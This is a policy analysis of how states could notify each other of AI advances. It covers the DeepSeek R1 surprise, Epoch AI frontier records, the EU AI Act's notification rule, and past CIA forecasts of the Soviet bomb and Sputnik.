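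There is less direct evidence about American officials. Mulligan and Zegart both said the government was caught by surprise, but neither was speaking for it, and Trump's "wake-up call" remark does not show what he had expected. According to Zegart, the prevailing view in Washington was that the United States was far ahead in large language models. But the officials Mulligan's team briefed had heard that OpenAI's lead might last only until early 2025. If they believed it, they had reason to expect some competitor to catch up around then, although nobody had told them to expect a Chinese one.

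CSIS identified a more specific error through conversations with government sources. The officials who designed the October 2022 export controls expected them to leave Chinese customers with the V100, a much weaker chip from 2017. They assumed Nvidia would need several years to design a new, compliant chip for China. Instead, Nvidia modified its existing products. It could reduce the connection speed of a finished A100 by blowing tiny fuses on the chip, without reducing its processing power. The H800, on which DeepSeek trained V3, required only minor redesign.

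Former officials told CSIS that the government understood the problem by December 2022 but did not close the gap until October 2023. The people who worked on the controls therefore knew, two years before V3, that Chinese companies were buying far better chips than the government had intended. Other officials may still have believed that the controls were holding China back. So only some members of the US government were surprised, and the published accounts do not show which ones.

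DeepSeek's own researchers were surprised by something different, a habit that R1-Zero developed during training. The model began to stop partway through a solution and reconsider its approach, without having been given any examples of this. The researchers called it an "aha moment" for themselves as well as for the model. They had expected trial and error to improve the model's reasoning, but apparently not to produce this habit.

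### Was only the developer unexpected?

Amodei gave the most detailed argument that the only news was DeepSeek's nationality. He guessed that the cost of reaching a given capability falls about fourfold each year, so a model as good as Claude 3.5 Sonnet should cost three to four times less to train about a year later. He thought V3 was weaker than Sonnet, which accounted for another factor of two, so a cost eight times lower would have been normal. He concluded that V3 was "on-trend at best and probably not even that", and that the difference this time was that a Chinese company was the first to demonstrate the expected saving.

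Amodei's claim that V3's cost was on trend depends on two numbers that outsiders cannot check: what Sonnet cost to train, and his guess at how fast training costs now fall. He revealed only that Sonnet cost "a few" tens of millions of dollars. With his factor of eight, V3 is on trend if Sonnet cost about $45 million. The research institute Epoch AI has estimated that better algorithms cut the computation required threefold a year, which makes the overall factor six and the matching cost for Sonnet about $33 million. Both figures fit Amodei's description. But his own team's 2020 estimate was a factor of only 1.68 a year. At that rate, V3 would be clearly cheaper than the trend unless Sonnet cost less than about $19 million. Amodei thought the 2020 estimate was out of date, and it did not include better hardware.

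CSIS reached the same conclusion by comparing AI with Moore's law, the observation that computer chips roughly double in performance for the same money every two years. People have long been able to predict that improvement without knowing which company would achieve it. On this view, some laboratory was bound to reach V3's level at about V3's cost, and only its identity was in doubt. Brundage described a similar pattern from his time at OpenAI. Other companies typically matched its models within months, and for much less money, because they could build on published methods.

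The opposing view is that the low cost was unexpected too. *DeepSeek's Lesson*, a RAND commentary from early February 2025, described the $5.6 million figure as a challenge to assumptions about the resources advanced AI requires. Brundage himself believed that powerful AI is cheaper to build than almost anyone can intuitively grasp. Amodei and RAND could both be right, because they were describing the expectations of different observers.

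V3 could also have set a record for low cost while being on trend if, as Amodei suggested, DeepSeek was the first to show publicly that a company could train a model of this quality so cheaply. An observer who shared his forecast would have expected the record, but not that DeepSeek would set it. An investor who thought that such a model must cost hundreds of millions of dollars would have been surprised by what the whole industry could do, even if an American company had published the figure.

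There is less evidence that the open release surprised anyone who followed DeepSeek. The company had published the weights of earlier models, and V3's had been available since December. R1 continued this practice with a better model. OpenAI kept o1's weights private and showed users only a summary of its reasoning, whereas DeepSeek let them read all of it. Amodei suspected that this visible reasoning was one of the main causes of the attention R1 received. Willison (2025) pointed out in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a note on Amodei's essay, that the essay did not mention the open weights.

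Openness also changed the consequences for governments. Tim Fist told Congress that DeepSeek was about eight months behind the best American models, which made the comparison with Sputnik technically misleading. But China was giving away near-frontier models worldwide, which the Soviet Union had not done with its satellite technology. A government might have predicted R1's scores correctly and still been unprepared for how quickly people in other countries would adopt it.

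Calling the developer unexpected can mean either that it was Chinese or that it was small. Amodei, Mulligan and CSIS all stressed that the laboratory was Chinese. Second Thoughts, in *China’s DeepSeek Adds a Weird New Data Point to The AI Race*, emphasized its small size, reportedly 100 to 150 engineers, and did not think that China had caught up. Had Alibaba or another large Chinese company released R1, the first three would have been just as surprised, but observers who already rated those companies highly might not have been. A forecast for China should cover the best of all its laboratories, so an agency that tracked only the largest ones could easily have set its forecast too low.

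Zegart found that DeepSeek had also upset many Americans' assumption that China's best researchers learned their skills in the United States. She and a research assistant gathered information on 201 of the 223 contributors to the company's five papers, and more than half had never trained outside China. The surprise was therefore partly about where the talent had come from, and that part would have been just as great if R1 had scored a few points lower.

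The claim that people were surprised only by who built the model therefore fits AI company staff best. It is at most half true of investors, who reacted mainly to the apparent cost. For officials, there is too little evidence to tell whether the surprise was China's progress or the failure of the chip controls.

### What an earlier warning could have told Washington

If China had been required to give notice of R1, it could have told Washington that a Chinese laboratory had a working reasoning model, but the November preview had already made this public. If DeepSeek began work on R1 only after OpenAI announced o1 on 12 September, the preview came at most about eleven weeks into the project. To give notice before the preview, China would have needed DeepSeek to report to Beijing as soon as it had a result.

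After November, a notice could have added the final scores and the release date. Heim and Huang believed that DeepSeek had timed R1 for the inauguration to shake American confidence, much as Huawei had launched its phone during the US commerce secretary's visit to China. They inferred the motive from the date, which may have been a coincidence. If they were right, advance notice would have spoiled the effect, and China would have had a reason to delay the notice. Either way, a confidential message between governments would not have reached investors, who reacted more strongly than anyone.

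Information about DeepSeek's chips would have been the most useful to American officials, who wanted to know how many it had, of what kind, and whether it had obtained any illegally. SemiAnalysis claimed that the company had at least 10,000 H100s, a chip that Nvidia could never legally sell to China, while DeepSeek said it had trained V3 on H800s. CSIS pointed out that a company with illegal chips would have good reason to hide them. Beijing would have been just as unlikely to volunteer such details, and a notification duty that covered only the model's capability would not have required it to.

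DeepSeek published R1's weights and methods, which gave American officials a way to check its claims that a private notice could not have given them. In the first week after R1's release, some commentators called the results a Chinese "psyop", and officials could have dismissed a confidential message in the same way. Outside researchers began to reproduce the work within weeks. If DeepSeek had kept R1 secret, it would not have released a preview in November or a paper in January that others could test. Washington might then have first heard of the model through a notice, and officials would have had to decide whether to believe it.

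## The world's best models as the baseline

If the baseline is the world frontier, states can give notice of every new record without having to forecast anything. Officials still need to know which system is the best in the world and how much better a new one is. For most capabilities, that means relying on published test results.

### How researchers measure the frontier

Any single test soon stops being useful for comparing the best models, because they come to answer nearly every question correctly. The research institute Epoch AI therefore combines results from more than 50 tests in the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) and resembles one used in educational testing to compare students who sat different exams.

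Each model has a capability (C), and each test has a difficulty (D) and a slope (α). Epoch AI's *Methodology* relates them as follows:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50 per cent. A test's slope determines how sharply it separates models near that point. For example, ARC-AGI and WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning tasks, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.21 and 0.08 respectively. A model at 140 on the index should score 25 per cent on ARC-AGI and 39 per cent on WeirdML. A model at 150 should score 72 per cent on ARC-AGI and 59 per cent on WeirdML.

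Epoch AI estimates the models' capabilities and the tests' difficulties and slopes together, from test scores alone. It set the arbitrary scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only the differences between models are meaningful. The other models' scores have 90 per cent intervals, which are between 5 and 6.5 points wide for the models that set records in 2026.

A gain of 2 points would take a model from 50 to 60 per cent on ARC-AGI, but only from 50 to 54 per cent on WeirdML. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon, the length of task a model can complete. At that rate, a model that gained 2 points could complete tasks about a third longer.

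A general capability score can hide large differences between skills. Epoch AI also publishes indices for mathematics, software engineering and cyber skills, and a model might score 160 in mathematics but only 155 overall. A specialised model may have a low general score despite being very capable in its own field. The cyber index includes tests that do not count towards the general one, so a new hacking record might leave the general frontier unchanged. A treaty would need a separate baseline for each skill it covered, including any that these indices leave out, such as biology.

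A developer can also keep a model off the index by publishing too few test results and giving outsiders no access. A model needs at least four results between 10 and 90 per cent to receive a general score.

### How often a trigger would have fired

In a table based on data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI marks 23 models as the state of the art at their release, but it keeps reasoning models and other models in separate series. Merging the two series by date removes five models that a reasoning model had already beaten. The merged series starts with GPT-4, at 126.19, followed by 17 models that each beat everything released earlier. Where several models came out on the same day, only the best one counts.

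| Released | Model | Developer | Score | Gain over previous record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | Anthropic | 126.51 | 0.32 |
| Apr 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo | OpenAI | 127.61 | 1.10 |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o | OpenAI | 128.80 | 1.19 |
| Jun 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 130.00 | 1.20 |
| Sep 2024 | o1-mini | OpenAI | 136.64 | 6.64 |
| Dec 2024 | o1 | OpenAI | 142.67 | 6.03 |
| Mar 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 144.63 | 1.96 |
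| Apr 2025 | o3 | OpenAI | 147.06 | 2.43 |
| Jun 2025 | o3-pro | OpenAI | 147.51 | 0.45 |
| Aug 2025 | GPT-5 | OpenAI | 150.00 | 2.49 |
| Oct 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | OpenAI | 150.29 | 0.29 |
| Nov 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 153.06 | 2.77 |
| Dec 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 155.07 | 2.01 |
| Feb 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | 156.22 | 1.15 |
| Mar 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 158.55 | 2.33 |
| Apr 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 161.71 | 3.16 |
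| Jun 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 162.48 | 0.77 |

If every new record had triggered a notification, there would have been 17 notifications between February 2024 and June 2026, about one every seven weeks. Requiring a model to beat the previous record by at least 2 points would have reduced the total to eight, and requiring at least 3 points would have reduced it to three.

A margin over the previous record also lets progress build up unreported. Together, the first four models in the table raised the frontier by almost 4 points, but none raised it by more than 1.2. Negotiators could avoid this by measuring the 2-point margin from the last model a state reported. The count would then be nine, because GPT-4o would have exceeded that margin.

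GPT-5.2 Pro's margin over Gemini 3 Pro depends on which table is used. In the September table, it was 2.01 points, just enough for a notice. In the table that Epoch AI published with an analysis of how long models stay in the lead, it was only 1.29 points (154.72 against 153.43). Epoch AI refits the index as it adds models and tests, so old scores can change. The intervals around the two scores overlap in both tables.

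Even the order of the models can change between editions. The news site ProPakistani reported that Claude Fable 5 led GPT-5.5 Pro by 161 to 160 when it came out in June 2026. The table in the analysis of leads has GPT-5.5 Pro ahead by 161.29 to 161.00, and the September table puts Fable 5 back in front. A treaty would have to name the edition that counts. Otherwise, a state could find months later that a new edition required a notice that the edition available at the time did not.

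In its analysis of leads, Epoch AI also counted 17 leading models after GPT-4, but its list ends with GPT-5.5 Pro, whereas the 17 above end with Fable 5. Epoch AI ranked models by their central scores, without requiring a statistically significant difference, and warned that several leads would have lasted longer if it had required one.

In the September table, OpenAI set 12 of the 17 records, Anthropic three and Google two. The leading company changed only nine times because OpenAI often overtook itself. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year while today's top models barely survive seven* described the result as the lead having "changed hands 17 times", which could suggest 17 changes of company. A trigger based on changes of company would not have fired for o1, GPT-5 or GPT-5.5 Pro, which each gained more than 2 points over an earlier OpenAI model.

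No Chinese model appears in the table. The two that came closest to the record at their release were Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking in July 2025, 2.74 points below, and DeepSeek's R1, 2.95 points below. The real gaps may have been wider, because both are open-weight models and Epoch AI cites some evidence that developers optimise such models more aggressively for tests.

Yet Chinese laboratories were advancing throughout the period. According to the September table, they raised the best Chinese score 15 times between February 2024 and early June 2026, seven times by 2 points or more. DeepSeek's R1 scored 6.6 points higher than its V3 had less than four weeks earlier, a gain almost as large as the one o1-mini made over the previous world record. If gains at the world frontier had triggered notification, Washington would have sent Beijing 17 notices and received none.

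### Records compared with a forecast of the frontier

The faster the frontier advances, the more often new models will meet a fixed margin. Epoch AI found that the frontier rose by 6 points a year before reasoning models and has risen by 14 points a year since. A 2-point gain takes about four months at the older rate and about seven and a half weeks at the newer one. All eight gains of at least 2 points came from reasoning models. Routine models can therefore end up meeting a margin that only exceptional models once met.

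A forecast of the frontier would adjust for this. Epoch AI fits a straight line to the records of reasoning models, refits it to 500 resampled versions of the data, and allows for the scatter of models around it. The upper end of the resulting range is a 95th percentile, the cut-off used above to define a frontier-relative surprise. For 31 December 2026, the line is at 169.9 and the 95th percentile is at 176.3. A model that scored 170 that day might well set a record, but it would be on trend and would not surprise an observer using this forecast.

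None of the 13 record-setting reasoning models exceeded the 95th percentile for its date. This is weak evidence that they were predictable, because the trend line was fitted to those same models. Comparing them with the trend line for non-reasoning models is more informative, because that line represents what an observer would have predicted if they expected the older methods to continue. Its 95th percentile for mid-December 2024 is about 139.2, and o1 scored 142.67, so o1 was a frontier-relative surprise for such an observer.

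o1-mini would not have surprised the same observer, even though it made the largest gain in the table. The older trend already allowed for scores up to about 137.7 that September, because the record was overdue for a rise. R1 would not have been a surprise either, since its score of 139.72 was just below the cut-off of about 139.8. This comparison still relies on some hindsight, because the non-reasoning line includes models released up to February 2025.

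Forecasts of this kind could also reveal a change in the speed of progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* proposes using the same framework to detect rapid accelerations, which some researchers expect if AI systems begin to automate AI research. A break in the trend may matter more to a receiving state than any single record.

### The European Union's rule

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, already contains a notification rule based on the frontier. Article 3(64) defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model with such capabilities counts as a systemic-risk model. Article 52 then requires its developer to notify the European Commission without delay, and no later than two weeks after the model meets the condition or the developer learns that it will.

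The word "match" makes this rule broader than one triggered only by new records, because a company that catches up with the leader must notify the Commission even though the frontier has not moved. But the definition sets no numerical limit on how far behind a model can be and still count as a match. R1 was almost 3 points behind o1 on Epoch AI's index but roughly equal to it on some mathematics tests, so lawyers could argue either way about whether R1 matched the most advanced models.

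Article 51 presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. A developer may still argue that its model poses no systemic risk, and the Commission may reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk, for instance after an alert from its scientific panel, and can amend the threshold as technology changes.

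Computation has become a poor guide to the frontier. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 operations in 2023, about twice the EU threshold. It estimates 3.5 × 10^24 for DeepSeek's R1 and 9.7 × 10^24, just under the threshold, for DeepSeek's V4-Pro, released in April 2026. V4-Pro scores about 23 points higher than GPT-4 on the index, yet on these estimates it used less than half the computation. The presumption would not have covered either DeepSeek model, although the Commission could still have examined their capabilities directly.

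The EU rule differs from a duty between states. A company reports to a public authority that can fine it, and the same rule applies to American and Chinese companies that offer their models in the EU. No authority has such power over the American and Chinese governments. The Act also does not require the Commission to pass a company's notification on to another government. And it excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, which are probably the ones rival governments would most want to hear about.

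The EU rule also applies to models that every expert had predicted. This suits a regulator that wants to supervise all the most powerful models, but a government that wants warning of the unexpected ones would have to identify them itself.

### Models outside the public frontier

The table lists models by release date, but a developer knows about its model earlier. OpenAI announced o3's results in December 2024, but the model enters the table only at its release in April 2025. By release date, R1 was about 3 points behind the frontier when it came out. If o3 counts from its announcement, the gap was more than 7 points, assuming the released version was as capable as the one OpenAI had tested.

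The results for o3 were at least public. Companies also use models internally before announcing them, and sometimes give them only to selected partners. Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician, which it marks as unreleased, among the entries without a score. Outsiders may know that such a system exists but not know how far it has moved the frontier.

Claude Mythos Preview is the most important case so far. In April 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), Anthropic announced that the model could find software vulnerabilities autonomously and that partners in the Project Glasswing programme had already been using it to find and fix bugs. Early access let these partners repair software before others could use a similar model to attack it. It also meant that they knew about the capability before the public did.

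Luke Emberson, a researcher at Epoch AI, found that 21 notable organisations disclosed around 1,500 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity in June 2026, more than three and a half times the monthly record before Mythos. The timing suggests that AI was finding flaws on a large scale, but we can't tell from a monthly total which tool found each one. Other models were improving too, and organisations may have been looking harder after the announcement.

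Mythos is not among the 17 records. The table in the analysis of leads lists an early version, but without a score or release date. A trigger tied to the general index would therefore not have fired, even though the model was restricted because of its hacking skills. A trigger tied to a cyber index might have fired if someone had run the tests and the notifying state had seen the results.

The timing of a notice would have mattered a great deal. Beijing could have learned little about the model's existence from a notice sent after the April announcement, beyond what was already in the news. A notice sent when Anthropic first measured the capability might have given Chinese organisations time to check their own software, but it would also have alerted a rival government to a powerful hacking tool while many of the flaws it could find were still unpatched.

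Mythos also shows how a model could alarm a state without surprising it. Anthropic had set records before, so a foreign agency that followed the field would have forecast a high level of capability for the company, with a cut-off not far below the cut-off for the world as a whole. The agency could have expected a model this strong from Anthropic that year and still been alarmed when it arrived, because its own government's software might contain the flaws that the model could find. A rule that covered only surprises might not have required notice in that case.

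Developers may measure their hidden models on scales that no one else can check. Anthropic keeps an internal version of the capabilities index, according to *Epoch AI*, a page of third-party notes on Anthropic's documentation. The internal version covers about 300 models and hundreds of tests, most of them internal, and its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones. If that is right, Anthropic could tell the US government that a new model had beaten the company's previous best by 5 points, and neither Washington nor Beijing could work out how far the model was ahead of the public frontier.

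Hidden models also make it hard for a state to know whether it has set a record. Suppose the best published model scores 162, an American company has an unreleased model that scores 168, and a Chinese laboratory reaches 165. If the baseline is the public frontier, China has to give notice. The United States then learns how far China has come, while China wrongly believes that its laboratory leads the world.

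If the baseline is the true frontier, the United States has to report its unreleased model first. The Chinese model at 165 is then no longer a record, so China doesn't have to report it. The more faithfully the leading state reports its hidden models, the less the state behind it has to report. Washington would not be notified of a 3-point advance on the public frontier by the rival it most wanted to watch.

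## What governments expect of their rivals, and how wrong they have been

A treaty could instead use the receiving state's expectations of its rival as the baseline. A Chinese advance might then require a notice even if an American laboratory already had a better model. But the parties would first need to know what the receiving state expected. Governments form expectations from secret intelligence, equipment supplies, tests of released models, company briefings and public statements, and any of these can mislead them.

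### Where expectations come from

Intelligence agencies write formal estimates, but what they publish about AI is too vague to serve as a baseline. In March 2026, US intelligence leaders presented senators with a threat assessment that named China "the most capable competitor" to the United States, according to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026). That phrase ranks China but gives no level of capability or date, so almost no new Chinese model could contradict it. Classified estimates may be more exact.

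Analysts can also count chips, which are easier to observe than research progress. Heim estimated in *Chinese AI Will Match America's* that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had made about 3 million AI chip dies for Huawei through a proxy company, in breach of US export rules. These gave China the computing power of about 1 million Nvidia H100s. Even the highest estimates of chip smuggling typically ran to tens of thousands of chips, so an analyst who looked only for smuggling would have missed a far larger supply.

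But a government can't tell from an accurate count of a rival's chips how good the rival's best model will be. Heim estimated that the United States had roughly ten times China's computing capacity, yet he forecast that China would probably match American models in 2025. He argued that a shortage of chips limits a single training run less than it limits how many people can use a country's AI and how many experiments its laboratories can run.

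Governments can test a rival's publicly released models. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, has tested Chinese models from DeepSeek and the Kimi series. Such tests cover only released models, on tasks the testers chose, so they cannot show what a laboratory has built since.

Companies know more about unreleased work, at least their own, but they may disagree about the competition. In 2025 an American AI executive told a congressional committee that some in the industry claimed a lead of 18 months over China, but that the true figure was "closer to three months". Companies also have an interest in what officials believe, since a small lead may justify public support and a large one may reassure investors. According to *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, American intelligence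 officers need approval before they can approach an American company directly, because their agencies treat this as foreign intelligence collection.

### The Soviet atomic test of 1949

Outsiders rarely see what a government expected before a rival surprised it. The first Soviet atomic bomb is an exception, because the CIA later declassified its forecasts. The table shows how they changed. The last estimate came from a joint committee of the CIA, the State Department, the armed forces and the Atomic Energy Commission.

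| Date of estimate | Earliest date for a Soviet bomb | Most probable date |
|---|---|---|
| October 1946 | 1950 | Between 1950 and 1953 |
| December 1947 | 1951 | None given, but "doubtful" before 1953 |
| July 1948 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |
| July 1949 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, about ten months before the earliest date in the last estimate and almost four years before the most probable date. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury 2005) observes that three years of analysis had made the forecasts more precise but less accurate.

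Steury wrote that the CIA last repeated its forecast on 24 August, five days before the test. Burr (2009), who edited a collection of the declassified records, found that a CIA office repeated it as late as 20 September, when another part of the US government already knew the test had happened. By then an American aircraft had collected radioactive traces of the explosion, and leading scientists had endorsed the conclusion that it came from a bomb. President Truman announced the test on 23 September.

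Congress and the CIA disagreed about whether this counted as a surprise. The agency's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, told a committee in October, "I don't think we were taken by surprise". He said the forecast was off by only a few months, but he was measuring from the earliest date it gave. The committee's chairman, Senator Brien McMahon, read out the most probable date, and Senator Eugene Milliken called the forecast a "very bad mis-estimate".

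Hillenkoetter's words from the year before weaken his defence. His memorandum to Truman, *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948), gave mid-1950 as the earliest date by which a Soviet bomb was "remotely possible". He attached no number to the phrase, but he can hardly have meant that there was a 5 per cent chance of a bomb a year earlier. The Soviet test was therefore a rival-relative surprise for the CIA, but not a surprise about the frontier, since the United States had tested a bomb in July 1945.

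Later writers have sometimes exaggerated the error. Langan Riekhof and Lin (2026) wrote in *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise* that the test came at least five years earlier than American estimates, but the 1948 memorandum they cited gave a most probable date less than four years after the test.

The mistake began with a shortage of direct evidence. Soviet scientists had stopped publishing on atomic energy, so CIA analysts tried to estimate the programme's progress from its supply of uranium. Pre-war geological surveys suggested that the Soviet Union had little good ore. The United States and Britain had bought up supplies elsewhere, and Western export controls covered the equipment for processing the ore. A March 1948 estimate relied heavily on the assumption that these controls were working. In fact, the Soviet Union had been mining usable deposits in the Urals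 since 1946.

The CIA received evidence against its uranium figures. In January 1947, a source in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that a chemical plant there was sending the Soviet Union 30 tons of very pure calcium a month. The United States produced 3 to 5 tons a year. Calcium of that purity had no use outside the nuclear industry, and 30 tons a month was enough to produce up to 60 tons of uranium metal. The analysts calculated this themselves, but concluded from the geological figures that the Soviet Union couldn't have that much uranium.

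They also assumed that the Soviet Union would take at least as long as the United States had to get from a small test reactor to a bomb test. American scientists first ran such a reactor in December 1942 and tested a bomb 31 months later. In June 1947 the analysts believed that the Soviet Union had, at most, a reactor of that kind. Adding 31 months gave January 1950, which they called "the absolute lower limit".

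That calculation left out the advantages of coming second. Soviet scientists knew that a bomb could work. They had help from German specialists and had read what the United States published after the war. Soviet spies had also penetrated the American project, which saved a year or two, according to Burr. Without the spies, the test might have come as late as August 1951, still almost two years before mid-1953, so espionage explains at most about half of the error. Analysts could make a similar mistake about Chinese AI if they assumed that a Chinese laboratory had to repeat every step its American competitors had taken. The laboratory could read their papers or, as OpenAI alleges of DeepSeek, train on their models' outputs.

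Better intelligence did not correct the predicted date. A State Department note described the July 1949 estimate as the first to rest on reliable evidence rather than educated guesses. The committee had proof of a large Soviet programme to make heavy water, which some reactors need, and signs of a finished plant for extracting plutonium. According to the note, the Soviet Union could not have a bomb before mid-1951 if it relied on heavy water alone. After the test, CIA's *Estimate of Status of Atomic Warfare in the USSR* (1949) concluded that a Soviet reactor must have been producing plutonium since about October 1948, some nine months before the committee wrote its last forecast.

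Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee forecast a bomb by January 1951, which was closer, but it too had relied mainly on uranium supplies. The two allies made the same error because they shared much of their evidence, so averaging their forecasts would have done little to correct it.

American officials then made the opposite mistake and overestimated Soviet capability. By early October 1949, Air Force intelligence believed the Soviet Union could already deliver atomic weapons to targets in the north-western United States. According to Burr, the Soviet Union had only a handful of deliverable weapons by the end of 1951 and did not produce them in quantity until 1953.

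Burr thought Truman's announcement of the Soviet test probably stunned Stalin and the Politburo too, because they did not know that the United States could detect a test from the air. They had hoped to keep the bomb secret so that the United States would have no reason to speed up its own programme. A notification duty triggered by American expectations would have required Stalin to disclose the bomb he wanted to keep secret.

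### Sputnik

US intelligence was much more accurate eight years later, when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik on 4 October 1957. In December 1955 the agencies had estimated that it could put a simple satellite into orbit by 1958, and in March 1957 they moved the date up to 1957. Ryan and Keeley (2017), in *Sputnik and US Intelligence*, therefore called the launch neither a surprise nor an intelligence failure for the officials concerned.

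CIA scientists had even erred on the early side. In January 1956 they thought a launch possible in late 1956 or early 1957 if Moscow spared no effort. They may have learned from the Soviet bomb test in 1949, but they also had an easier task. The Soviet government had never announced a date for the bomb, but it announced its satellite plans in 1955, and Soviet scientists discussed them at conferences.

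The forecasts concerned what the Soviet Union could do, rather than what it would do or on which day. The CIA acknowledged this in a 1958 review: "we had not predicted that the Soviets would launch a satellite." The signals in the final months conflicted. A Soviet scientist said in July that the launch would come in September or October. According to CIA notes on the declassified records, the agency's scientific office had reported in June that a launch was imminent. Yet on 5 July the agency's director, Allen Dulles, wrote that his staff had too little evidence to estimate when it would happen. A CIA report of 30 September, four days before Sputnik reached orbit, gave the impression that no launch was near.

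Ryan and Keeley wrote in the CIA's own journal, and the agency had an interest in showing that it had given good warning. But they also reported that an internal review found the March 1957 estimate, which got the year right, to be based more on "educated guesses" than on hard facts.

President Eisenhower had heard these forecasts and remained calm. He had chosen a scientific satellite that would not be ready until 1958 over an Army proposal that could have been ready a year earlier, because he did not see the launch as a race. His staff secretary, Andrew Goodpaster, recalled that Sputnik mattered to Eisenhower as evidence about Soviet long-range missiles, which had worried him for years. Eisenhower had judged the Soviet Union correctly, but he had expected much less trouble from the American press and Congress than he got.

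Many members of Congress had less information than the president. The CIA briefed the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy five times on Soviet missiles in 1956 and 1957, and the Senate Armed Services Committee three times, but its records of those briefings do not mention a satellite forecast. Senator Richard Russell, who chaired the Armed Services Committee, said the agency had kept senior members fully informed. William Minshall, an Ohio congressman who had probably never seen the forecasts, accused the CIA of being "asleep at the switch".

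Accounts of the American public's reaction to Sputnik differ. The satellite "stunned the American public and press", according to CIA's *Sputnik* (2017). But the surveys summarised in International Affairs Seminars of Washington's *American Reactions to Crisis* (1958) found the public less excited. Gallup found that only about half of respondents were surprised. In another poll, 13 per cent thought the United States had fallen dangerously behind, while 46 per cent thought it was at least level. The social psychologist Donald Michael told the seminar that any trauma had occurred in Washington, where leaders judged the public mood by the newspapers.

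Six months before Sputnik's launch, half of Americans had never heard of an earth satellite. They had no expectations for Sputnik to exceed, which may be why many of them were not surprised. Likewise, a treaty could not use a ministry's expectations as a baseline if the ministry had never considered when a rival might reach a given AI capability.

Langan Riekhof and Lin class Sputnik and DeepSeek together as achievements that shocked Americans because of who was responsible. They call an event a strategic surprise only if the officials who make policy on the matter did not expect it and it requires a major response. Sputnik may not meet this definition, because Eisenhower was expecting a satellite. It still led to large changes in American policy, because people with less information than the president demanded a response.

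### How far behind are Chinese models?

Estimates of China's lag in AI range from weeks to years, largely because they measure different things. There are at least three estimates for DeepSeek's R1. On Epoch AI's general index, the first model to pass R1's score was o1, released in December 2024, which puts R1 less than two months behind. Counting instead from that September, when OpenAI published o1's mathematics scores, the lag was just over four months. Tim Fist put it at about eight months in testimony to Congress.

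Scores on the index are comparable over time. For each of three Chinese models from above, this table lists the first model from any country to exceed its score.

| Chinese model | Released | First model to pass its score | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | o1, December 2024 | 1–2 months |
| Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking | July 2025 | o3, April 2025 | About 3 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | April 2026 | GPT-5, August 2025 | About 8 months |

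These lags are approximate, and each could be wrong by two or three months in either direction if the Chinese scores are as uncertain as those of recent record-setting models. The lags are measured between public releases, so they leave out any lead American companies had in unreleased models.

On DeepSeek's own tests, V4 was only three to six months behind American models, compared with about eight on the index. A developer can choose tests that suit its model, whereas the index combines many. The lag also varies by skill. The UK AI Security Institute's figure of 4 to 7 months covers only cyber tasks, so it could be correct even if the lag in mathematics were a year.

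By the index, Heim's forecast for 2025 was too favourable to China. The closest Chinese models that year were almost 3 points below the record, and V4-Pro was about 9 points below a model OpenAI had released a month earlier. However, Heim did not define "match", and Alibaba's model was only a few months behind. Governments can also overestimate a rival, as the Air Force did in October 1949, but a notification duty triggered by surprise would cover only cases in which they underestimated it.

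Officials often talk about chips when the public is thinking about models. Bessent said in an interview on 20 November 2026, reported by Reuters, that the Chinese were "probably many years behind" in building their own AI chips. Heim had estimated that the chips TSMC made for Huawei were about four years behind the best American ones. Both claims are consistent with Chinese models lagging by eight months. But an official who applied "many years behind" to models would be badly surprised by the next Chinese release.

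Most public estimates of the gap come from Americans and concern China. Chris McGuire's remark that China is close enough to believe it can catch up is an American's reading of Chinese opinion. There is much less evidence of how far ahead Beijing thinks American laboratories are. Chinese officials can follow the same published scores, but those scores leave out models that American companies keep private, as Anthropic did at first with Claude Mythos Preview. A duty based on the receiving state's expectations would have to apply to both countries, but Washington could not tell from public sources when it had surprised Beijing.

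### How one surprise removes the next

Suppose that a model from a rival state arrives 4 months behind the frontier. One government had expected a lag of 12 months, with a standard deviation of 3 months, a measure of how uncertain it was. Another had expected 5 months, with a standard deviation of 2. Dividing each error by the standard deviation gives:

(12 − 4) / 3 = 2.7 deviations

(5 − 4) / 2 = 0.5 deviations

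If both forecasts follow a normal distribution, the first government had given a lag this short a 0.4 per cent chance (about 8 bits of surprise) and the second a 31 per cent chance (about 1.7 bits). With a 5 per cent cut-off, a lag would have to be shorter than about 7 months to surprise the first government and shorter than about 1.7 months to surprise the second.

A government's confidence matters as much as its central forecast. If the first government had still expected 12 months but with a standard deviation of 6, it would have given the result a 9 per cent chance and would not have been surprised. A government that admits it knows little about its rival would therefore receive fewer notices than one that is confident and wrong.

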